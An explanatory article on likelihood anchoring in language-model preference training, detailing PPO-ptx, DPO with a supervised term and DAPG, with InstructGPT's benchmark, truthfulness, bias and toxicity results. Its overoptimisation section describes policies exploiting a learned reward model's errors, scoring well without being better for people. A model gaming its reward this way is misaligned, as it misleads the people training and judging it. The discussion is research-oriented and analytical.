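# Likelihood anchoring: adding pretraining text or demonstrations to preference optimisation of language models

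## What is a likelihood anchor, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Preference training rewards a language model for answers that people rate highly. Likelihood anchoring adds a term to the training objective that also rewards the model for keeping a high probability on a fixed set of documents or answers. These can be pages from its original training corpus, demonstrations by human writers, or the preferred answers in a set of comparisons. The best-known example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

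### Likelihood, pretraining and demonstrations

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Because products of thousands of small numbers are unwieldy, researchers work with the logarithm, the log-likelihood:

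$$\log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the model itself, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. If the three tokens in a text get probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the text has a probability of 0.09 and a log-likelihood of about −2.4. The closer the log-likelihood is to zero, the more probable the text.

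Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average log-likelihood of a very large corpus. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality or later use. The resulting model has broad knowledge but continues text rather than following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to a much smaller collection of prompts, each with a demonstration of a good answer.

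### Rewards, PPO and the KL penalty

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this. For a prompt $x$, a labeller prefers a chosen answer $y_w$ to a rejected answer $y_l$, and a reward model learns to predict such choices by giving each answer a single score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference in scores into a probability:

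$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Labellers should prefer an answer about 73 per cent of the time if it leads by one point, and about 88 per cent of the time if it leads by two.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then trains the language model against these scores. The model samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers that of the others, while limiting the size of each update. Most implementations also subtract a KL penalty, a cost for drifting from a frozen copy of the model known as the reference policy (usually the model as it stood after SFT):

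$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

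Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling. It starts from the fact that the objective above has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a trainer can minimise directly on a fixed dataset of comparisons:

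$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. The gradient pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way. But because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

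### Two ways for preference training to go wrong

When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with PPO on prompts from OpenAI's customers, labellers much preferred the trained model's outputs to the original's. But scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers might leave models unaligned to avoid losing capability.

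Later papers put the tax into a formula. For a score $\Phi$ on a suite of general tests, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}})$$

the pretrained model's score minus that of the model after safety training. A closely related measure in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the reference policy as the baseline. The difference is easy to overlook. Suppose SFT costs a model three points and preference training another two. The tax is five points against the pretrained model but two against an SFT reference. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more loosely again, for a trade-off between alignment and the variety of a model's output. In what follows, the alignment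 tax means the loss of other abilities that comes with training on human preferences.

Overoptimisation is a failure on the preferences themselves. A learned reward only approximates human judgement, which is noisy to begin with: the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Under enough pressure, a policy finds answers that score well with the reward model without being any better for people. Gao and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training policies against weaker proxies of it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold reward first rose and then fell, even where the proxy reward went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

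$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and of its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, provided that the curve still holds so far out.

DPO trains no separate reward model, but it is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. According to a review, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline in quality can begin before the first pass through the data ends.

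The benefit of the KL penalty is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the initial policy but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Lambert (2026), however, says in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance but requires more training steps.

A model can suffer from one of these failures without the other. OpenAI's labellers clearly preferred the PPO models to GPT-3, so the reward was still a useful guide to their preferences, but the benchmark scores had already dropped. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used a KL penalty against overoptimisation and pretraining text against the benchmark losses. Researchers do not always distinguish the two failures. Lambert, for example, also uses "over-optimization" for a drop in performance outside the training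 distribution. The meaning of a claim that an anchor "prevents overoptimisation" therefore depends on what the researchers measured.

### The anchored objective

In general form, likelihood anchoring maximises

$$J(\theta) = J_{\mathrm{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{anchor}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

$J_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the objective used to train on the reward or the preferences, including any KL penalty; for DPO it is the negative of the loss. $D_{\mathrm{anchor}}$ is the fixed text, and $\lambda$ is the anchor weight. If the text consists of answers to prompts, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ replaces $\log\pi_\theta(z)$. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula reduces to ordinary preference training, and with a very large $\lambda$ it amounts to more pretraining or SFT.

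The formula doesn't specify which text to use, how much weight to give it or how to mix the two gradients. Of these choices, the text matters most for which abilities the anchor can preserve. Documents from the pretraining corpus cover a wide range of abilities, most of which never come up in the preference data. The chosen answers in a preference dataset cover only its own prompts, so it isn't obvious that keeping them probable would help preserve translation or reading comprehension.

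Weights are hard to compare between papers because the units differ. The objective that Ouyang and colleagues print contains the log-likelihood of a whole text. The version for DPO that Lambert gives divides by length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

For a 500-token answer, a coefficient of 1 on the average log-likelihood per token has the same effect as a coefficient of 0.002 on the summed log-likelihood. A trainer can compute the anchor and preference terms on the same examples and take a single gradient, or draw the anchor text separately and add its gradient to the preference gradient.

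The idea is older than InstructGPT. In continual learning, which trains one network on a succession of tasks, new training tends to erase old skills ("catastrophic forgetting"). One standard remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into later training. A pretraining mix is replay with the pretraining corpus as the earlier task.

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning used a similar combination for a different reason, to make agents learn faster. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games by adding a supervised loss on recorded human play to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action. The agent stored the demonstrations permanently but replaced its own older experience with new experience. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored better than a strong Q-learning baseline without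 demonstrations in 41 of 42 games. Its supervised loss required the demonstrator's action to beat every other action by a set margin in estimated value, so it was not a likelihood. A 2016 workshop paper, which Hester and colleagues name as the work closest to theirs, had instead used cross-entropy, which is a negative log-likelihood when applied to a demonstrated action.

The closest precursor to PPO-ptx, OpenAI's combination of PPO with pretraining gradients, comes from robotics. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move objects, open doors and use a hammer. (John Schulman, a co-author, also co-wrote the later InstructGPT paper.) Their method, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), began by imitating 25 demonstrations per task and then switched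 to reinforcement learning, but kept adding the log-likelihood gradient of those demonstrations to every update. In the hammer task, a policy trained by imitation alone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations included the swing, but training lost that information if it used them only for initialisation. The same argument applies to a language model that starts from pretrained weights and is never trained on pretraining text again.

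DAPG needed 5.8 hours of simulated robot time to reach a 90 per cent success rate at moving an object, while reinforcement learning from scratch with a carefully shaped reward needed 98 hours. Rajeswaran and colleagues did not want the demonstrations to hold back a policy that had come to match them, so the weight on the demonstrations included a factor that shrank by 5 per cent per iteration. By iteration 52, when the policy reached 90 per cent success, that factor was about 7 per cent of its initial value. An anchor against forgetting can't be phased out in the same way, because the old abilities remain at risk for as long as preference training continues.

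The three methods complete the general formula as follows.

| | PPO-ptx | DPO with a supervised term | DAPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main objective | Learned reward minus KL penalty | DPO loss on preference pairs | Reward for completing the task |
| Fixed data | Documents from the pretraining corpus | Chosen answers from the same pairs | 25 demonstrations per task |
| Anchor weight | Coefficient $\gamma$ | Coefficient $\alpha$, on log-likelihood per token | Starts at 0.1, times 0.95 per iteration, scaled by the policy's largest current advantage |
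| Mixing of gradients | Pretraining gradient added to the PPO gradient | One gradient of a combined loss | Sum of both gradients, then a joint rescaling |

"Advantage" in the last column is the amount by which an action does better than the policy's average from the same state.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Since the usual KL penalty also restrains the model, an anchor might look redundant. The two terms, however, measure different things. KL divergence is not symmetric, and its value depends on which distribution supplies the samples. The forward KL divergence from a fixed body of data to the model draws its samples from the data:

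$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[\log p_{\mathrm{data}}(z) - \log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first term inside the brackets does not contain $\theta$, so training cannot change it. Minimising the forward divergence is thus the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the data. Wang and colleagues derive this for pretraining and Lambert for SFT, and it holds for an anchor as well. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL divergence, with samples from the model in training:

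$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL term penalises the model for producing text that has low probability under the reference policy. It does very little to penalise the model for no longer producing certain text, because that text rarely appears in the samples.

If the target distribution is half English and half French, and training reduces the model's share of French to 1 per cent, the forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64, using natural logarithms. If the share of French falls further, to 0.01 per cent, the forward divergence rises to 3.91 but the reverse rises only to 0.69. If the model stopped producing French altogether, the forward divergence would be infinite, while the reverse would reach its maximum of $\log 2$, barely above 0.69.

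The choice of prompts also matters, because the penalty measures drift only on answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. If none of them calls for translation, the penalty does not directly measure changes in how the model translates, whereas the loss on a French page in the anchor text does. This difference in what the two terms measure does not show how much a model forgets in practice. All abilities share the same parameters, so a penalty that limits change on one kind of prompt may also limit it on others.

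Minimising a forward KL divergence does not by itself prevent forgetting. SFT does this too, and Lambert describes experiments in which SFT on new tasks made models forget more than reinforcement learning did. Minimising the divergence drew those models towards the new data and weakened their earlier abilities. An anchor draws a model towards the anchor's text in the same way, so whether it preserves the abilities at risk depends on whether that text includes examples of them.

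## How does PPO-ptx mix pretraining text into reinforcement learning?

PPO-ptx is ordinary PPO with a language-modelling gradient added to every update. Ouyang and colleagues turned to it after their first RLHF runs had lowered GPT-3's scores on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, two tests that ask questions about a short passage. In the notation used so far, they maximised

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

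The first expectation is the usual RLHF objective, with the KL penalty written out for a single answer $y$. The prompts $x$ came from OpenAI's customers, and the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ was a frozen copy of the model that reinforcement learning started from. The researchers set the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.02. In the second expectation, $z$ is a piece of text drawn at random from GPT-3's training data. They set the anchor weight $\gamma$ to 27.8. They call models trained with $\gamma = 0$ "PPO" and in most places use "InstructGPT" only for the PPO-ptx models.

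The policy generates the answers in the first expectation, so changing $\theta$ changes which answers it produces, and a trainer can only estimate the gradient from sampled answers and their scores. The text in the second expectation is fixed, and the gradient of that term is the same as in pretraining.

### One update, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues trained each model for 256,000 episodes. An episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. They worked through the episodes in batches of 512:

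1. The policy answers 512 prompts. It samples at a temperature of 1, which means that each token turns up with exactly the probability that the model gives it.
2. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scores each complete answer. The researchers had shifted its scale so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average.
3. The trainer subtracts the KL penalty token by token. A token with a probability of 0.4 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference policy costs 0.02 × ln 4, or about 0.03 points of reward.
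4. A value model, which began as a copy of the reward model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. From these predictions and the actual rewards, the trainer computes an advantage for each token.
5. The trainer splits the batch at random into eight minibatches of 64 answers. For the first minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient and stores it in a buffer.
6. It then computes the gradient of the log-likelihood on a set of pretraining texts, multiplies it by 27.8 and adds it to the same buffer.
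7. The optimiser, Adam, uses the sum to change the policy's parameters once. The trainer repeats steps 5 to 7 for the other seven minibatches, then discards the answers and samples a new batch.

The formulas behind steps 4 and 5 are standard. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, derive them for language models. Let $s_t$ be the text before token $t$, $V(s_t)$ the value model's prediction, and $r_t$ the reward at that token. For every token but the last, $r_t$ is just the KL penalty; the last token also receives the reward model's score. The prediction error at token $t$ and the advantage are

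$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} k^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

where $k$ lies between 0 and 1. (The general version also discounts later rewards, but OpenAI did not use a discount.) With $k = 0$, the advantage depends heavily on the value model being right. With $k = 1$, it depends on the rewards that actually followed, which removes that bias but makes the estimate noisier.

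PPO then compares the current probability of each token with its probability at the time of sampling, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

OpenAI set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12. In the first minibatch, $\rho_t$ is 1 and the clip has no effect. It can take effect in the other seven minibatches, because the parameters have changed by then.

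Zheng and colleagues write PPO-ptx as this clipped objective plus a separate term for the pretraining log-likelihood. Neither the clip nor the KL penalty applies to that term, so only the learning rate, the anchor weight and the competing PPO gradient limit how far one update can raise the probability of a pretraining text.

Training used 256,000 episodes, divided into 500 batches and 4,000 parameter updates. There were about 31,000 different prompts, so each came up about eight times. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every episode, or about 2 million in all. If these were spread evenly, each update used 512 pretraining examples and 64 answers.

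### Why a weight of 27.8 does not swamp the reward

With eight times as many examples and a coefficient of 27.8, the anchor looks as if it should overwhelm the reward. Part of the explanation is that the number means little by itself, since it depends on the scale of the reward and on how the code averages over tokens. But the gradients also behave differently. Leaving out the clip, the sum in the buffer is

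$$g \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})\Big]$$

The two parts have the same form. PPO weights each token of an answer by its advantage, which can be positive or negative, while the anchor gives every token of pretraining text the same positive weight. GPT-3, however, had already been through a long training run whose only purpose was to make such text probable. Suppose that this run ended at parameters $\theta_0$ close to a minimum of the pretraining loss. At $\theta_0$ the average anchor gradient is then close to zero, and nearby it is roughly

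$$-\gamma H(\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the pretraining loss. The anchor acts like a spring that starts slack and pulls harder as the model moves away. It is also stiffer in some directions than in others. A change in the parameters that makes ordinary web text much less probable meets strong resistance, while one that leaves such text about as probable as before meets almost none, even if it transforms the model's answers to customers.

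This textbook approximation helps to explain why Ouyang and colleagues needed so much pretraining text, though they don't make this argument themselves. Only the average gradient is close to zero near $\theta_0$. The gradient on a small set of documents mostly reflects which documents happen to be in it, and multiplying by 27.8 magnifies this noise too. Using more text reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many documents.

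The researchers varied the number of pretraining examples per episode while holding $\gamma$ constant. With four, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run, even though the anchor directly optimises that loss. With 32, people rated the answers more highly in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long. The researchers chose eight as a compromise between speed and the loss on pretraining text.

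### What the extra text costs to process

At eight examples per episode, a run took twice as long as the same run without the mix. If the added time grows in proportion to the number of examples, a run with 32 per episode would take about five times as long as one without the mix.

Processing eight texts takes no longer than one episode of reinforcement learning, probably because a model has to generate an answer one token at a time but can process all the tokens of an existing document in parallel. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Microsoft's open-source version of the InstructGPT pipeline. In their benchmark, generation made up about a fifth of the computation but took most of the time in a training iteration for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

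For the same reason, the anchor's share of the computation is likely to be larger than its share of the time. Training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. If each of the 2 million pretraining examples filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, they totalled about 4 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training on them would take about 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. The figure would be lower if the examples were shorter.

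Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the whole PPO-ptx run added less than 2 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning took even less, at 4.9 petaflop/s-days. The anchor was therefore practical for OpenAI. However, OpenAI still had the original pretraining data, which many other developers lack.

### The starting model had seen pretraining text too

Ouyang and colleagues began mixing in pretraining data before reinforcement learning. To make the starting model, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on their labellers' demonstrations for two epochs (passes through the data), with 10 per cent pretraining data mixed in. They chose the learning rate by looking for a low loss on both the demonstrations and the pretraining data.

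The researchers also tried mixes of 0 and 50 per cent, and one epoch instead of two. Only the 10 per cent mix stood out in human ratings after PPO, but they add that the results did not seem sensitive to the choice. This gives other developers only weak grounds for copying the setting.

Both the PPO and the PPO-ptx models started from a model trained with the 10 per cent mix and used it as the reference policy. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of pretraining text during reinforcement learning, but does not show how a pipeline without any such text after pretraining would have performed. The model labelled "SFT" in the results is a different one, trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, so the gap between SFT and PPO does not reflect reinforcement learning alone.

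### The cost in reward

These findings date from 2022 and concern GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The researchers ran many of their sweeps only on the smallest model.

On that model, they tried a range of values for $\gamma$ and measured the scores on SQuAD and DROP, along with the validation reward, which is the reward model's average score on prompts held out from training. From about $\gamma = 20$ upwards, the drops in score on both tests disappeared, though the tests differed in how sensitive they were to the coefficient. A KL penalty a hundred times stronger than the default did not remove the drops. The validation reward fell as $\gamma$ grew, but the fall was still small at some values where the test scores had recovered. The value of 27.8 is one of these, and it seemed to work for the larger models too.

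The researchers used SQuAD and DROP to study the coefficient, so the recovery on those two tests is partly due to tuning. Results on tests they didn't use to choose the coefficient are better evidence that the anchor preserves abilities in general.

Labellers seemed not to notice the lost reward, since their ratings of answers on a scale from 1 to 7 hardly depended on the exact value of $\gamma$. Perhaps the policy would have gained that reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, in which case losing it did no harm. But a seven-point scale may also be too coarse to show a small decline in quality.

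In direct comparisons, too, adding the mix did not much change labellers' preferences on prompts that customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models. But on prompts written for the original GPT-3, most of which are not phrased as instructions, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain this result, which is surprising because an anchor made of ordinary text might be expected to help most with prompts that look like ordinary text. They write in their introduction that PPO-ptx reduces the benchmark losses "without compromising labeler preference scores", which is fair for instructions but slightly too strong for the GPT-3 prompts.

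### Learning rate and length of training

The pretraining mix also made training more stable. For the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models, the researchers tried learning rates from $2.55\times10^{-6}$ to $2.55\times10^{-5}$. Without the mix, every run with a rate above $8.05\times10^{-6}$ diverged, meaning that training broke down. With the mix, the human ratings depended less on the learning rate. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the researchers had the resources to try only two rates, both below those at which the smaller models had diverged.

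They give no reason for this, but the optimiser may be a cause. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Large and noisy anchor gradients raise that estimate, which shrinks the part of each step that comes from the reward. At the same nominal learning rate, a PPO-ptx run may therefore learn from the reward more slowly than a plain PPO run. If so, part of the drop in validation reward at high $\gamma$ would also come from slower learning, and longer training might recover some of it. A test would have to compare runs at equal distances from the starting model, not at equal numbers of episodes.

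Ouyang and colleagues also trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the pretraining mix for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, using three random seeds. Early in training, the model scored higher than GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuAD, but its scores then fell and ended slightly below GPT-3's. The mix therefore slowed the decline in scores without stopping it, as one would expect from a term that competes with the reward at a fixed weight and protects the average probability of web text, not the ability to answer questions about a passage. In practice the problem was easy to avoid, because training this model beyond 256,000 episodes did not help anyway.

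### How later teams changed the recipe

Other developers have used the term with very different settings. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) confirms OpenAI's observations that the pretraining gradient works only with much more pretraining data than PPO data, and that its coefficient has to fall within a certain range. Too large a value made it much harder to align the model with the reward model, while too small a value barely reduced the alignment tax. The Qwen team also found that, with their reward model, the KL penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not code and mathematics.

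The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, nominally follows InstructGPT but uses a coefficient of 0.5 and about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. The coefficient is about 56 times smaller than OpenAI's, and the ratio of pretraining data to PPO data is 16 times smaller. The difference in coefficients may only reflect different units, but the difference in data is harder to dismiss. OpenAI saw the loss on pretraining text rise at a ratio of four, which is eight times InternLM2's. But a smaller coefficient would magnify the noise less, so a ratio that was too low for OpenAI need not be too low for InternLM2.

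Yao and colleagues included the pretraining term in DeepSpeed-Chat as an option called "mixture training". They remarked that other recent projects often omitted it, and warned that it takes extra memory and training time.

By 2025 at least one large system used the idea without PPO. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned from rewards through a squared-error loss that pushes the change in an answer's log-probability to be proportional to the gap between its reward and the average reward for that prompt. The developers added what they call a PTX loss, using hand-selected, high-quality samples instead of random pretraining text. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), this was meant to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks used in reinforcement learning. The developers credit the term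 with substantially improving generalisation, but they give neither its weight nor a comparison with a run that lacks it.

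## Which abilities and behaviours did the pretraining mix bring back?

Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3, the SFT model, plain PPO and PPO-ptx through the same public benchmarks. They tested each model with worked examples in the prompt ("few-shot") and without them ("zero-shot"). These are some of the scores at 175 billion parameters:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
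| SQuAD 2.0, zero-shot (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, and BLEU compares a translation with a human translation in a similar way. Both run from 0 to 100. In HellaSwag, the model picks which of several sentences best continues a paragraph.

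The effect of the pretraining mix is easiest to see as a share of what plain PPO had lost:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{PPO-ptx} - \text{PPO}}{\text{GPT-3} - \text{PPO}}$$

In the few-shot setting, the mix recovered all of the loss on SQuAD, 74 per cent of it on DROP and 76 per cent on translation. On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3. Of these four tests, the researchers used only SQuAD and DROP to tune the anchor weight. Scores also recovered on two other tests that were not used for tuning. On QuAC, which asks a series of questions about one passage, the few-shot score fell from 45.38 to 36.00 under PPO and rose to 46.99 with the mix. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 0.798 to 0.654 and rose to 0.788, though that test has only 104 questions.

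PPO left some scores unchanged and raised others. Few-shot accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews was 0.944 both before and after PPO. On RTE, a test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage, GPT-3 scored 0.614, PPO 0.711 and PPO-ptx 0.765.

PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag at all three model sizes, which may be partly due to how the test is scored. The researchers compared the average log-probability per token that a model gives to each continuation, which is close to the quantity that the anchor trains.

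### Weaker recovery without examples

Ouyang and colleagues write that PPO-ptx still lags behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation in the few-shot setting, although the largest PPO-ptx model is slightly ahead on SQuAD. In the zero-shot setting, PPO-ptx is behind on all three, by 4.5 points on SQuAD, 12.3 on DROP and 4.6 on translation, and the pretraining mix recovered only 15 per cent of the loss on DROP.

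Without examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered almost none of the smaller models' losses on SQuAD and DROP. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 45.37 on SQuAD with plain PPO and 45.46 with PPO-ptx, compared with 51.97 for GPT-3. On DROP, the 6-billion-parameter model scored lower with PPO-ptx (10.64) than with plain PPO (12.34). On QuAC, however, the 1.3-billion model's zero-shot score rose from 29.02 with plain PPO to 35.04 with PPO-ptx, above GPT-3's 32.13. With examples, the same model also recovered on SQuAD, from 48.11 to 58.33, close to GPT-3's 58.86. The researchers were therefore probably looking at few-shot scores when they reported that a large enough anchor weight removed this model's drops.

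Part of the zero-shot loss may come from answer format. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". The reply "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is correct, but only three of its twelve words match the expected answer, so it gets an F1 of only 40 on a plain count of overlapping words. Worked examples show the model that the answer should be short. The SFT model's results fit this explanation. It scored far below GPT-3 on DROP without examples but slightly above it with them, so it could evidently still read the passages.

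Plain PPO scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD even with examples in the prompt, a gap that format does not explain. The model seems to have lost an ability, perhaps the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, and the pretraining mix repaired this loss more fully than any other. The mix should help less than the few-shot scores suggest when users write instructions without examples.

### Truthfulness

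The same models also took tests of truthfulness, bias and toxicity. Here GPT-3's score is not something a developer would always want back.

| Measure, 175 billion parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers: examples | 0.284 | 0.515 | 0.755 | 0.712 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers: instruction | 0.570 | 0.665 | 0.879 | 0.815 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers: both | 0.438 | 0.852 | 0.944 | 0.610 |
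| Winogender, entropy: no instruction | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs, entropy: no instruction | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity: no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity: told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity: told to be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, on which models tend to repeat human misconceptions. Before each question, the researchers put six example questions and answers, an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, or both. That reply counts as true but uninformative.

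With both the examples and the instruction in the prompt, plain PPO gave true answers 94 per cent of the time and PPO-ptx 61 per cent, against 44 per cent for GPT-3. The pretraining mix thus removed two thirds of PPO's gain over GPT-3. The loss depended heavily on the prompt, falling to 9 per cent of the gain with the examples alone and 21 per cent with the instruction alone.

A simple return towards GPT-3 can't fully explain this either. Adding the instruction to the examples made GPT-3 and plain PPO more truthful but PPO-ptx less truthful, and Ouyang and colleagues do not discuss why. Some of the lost "true" answers were also not useful. With the instruction alone, half of plain PPO's answers were true but uninformative, compared with a third of PPO-ptx's, and PPO-ptx gave more answers that were both true and informative (49 per cent against 38).

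The clearest case is the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters. PPO raised its share of true answers from about a third to between 55 and 81 per cent, depending on the prompt. PPO-ptx lost nearly all of this gain, scoring between 30 and 36 per cent, within two percentage points of GPT-3 on every prompt.

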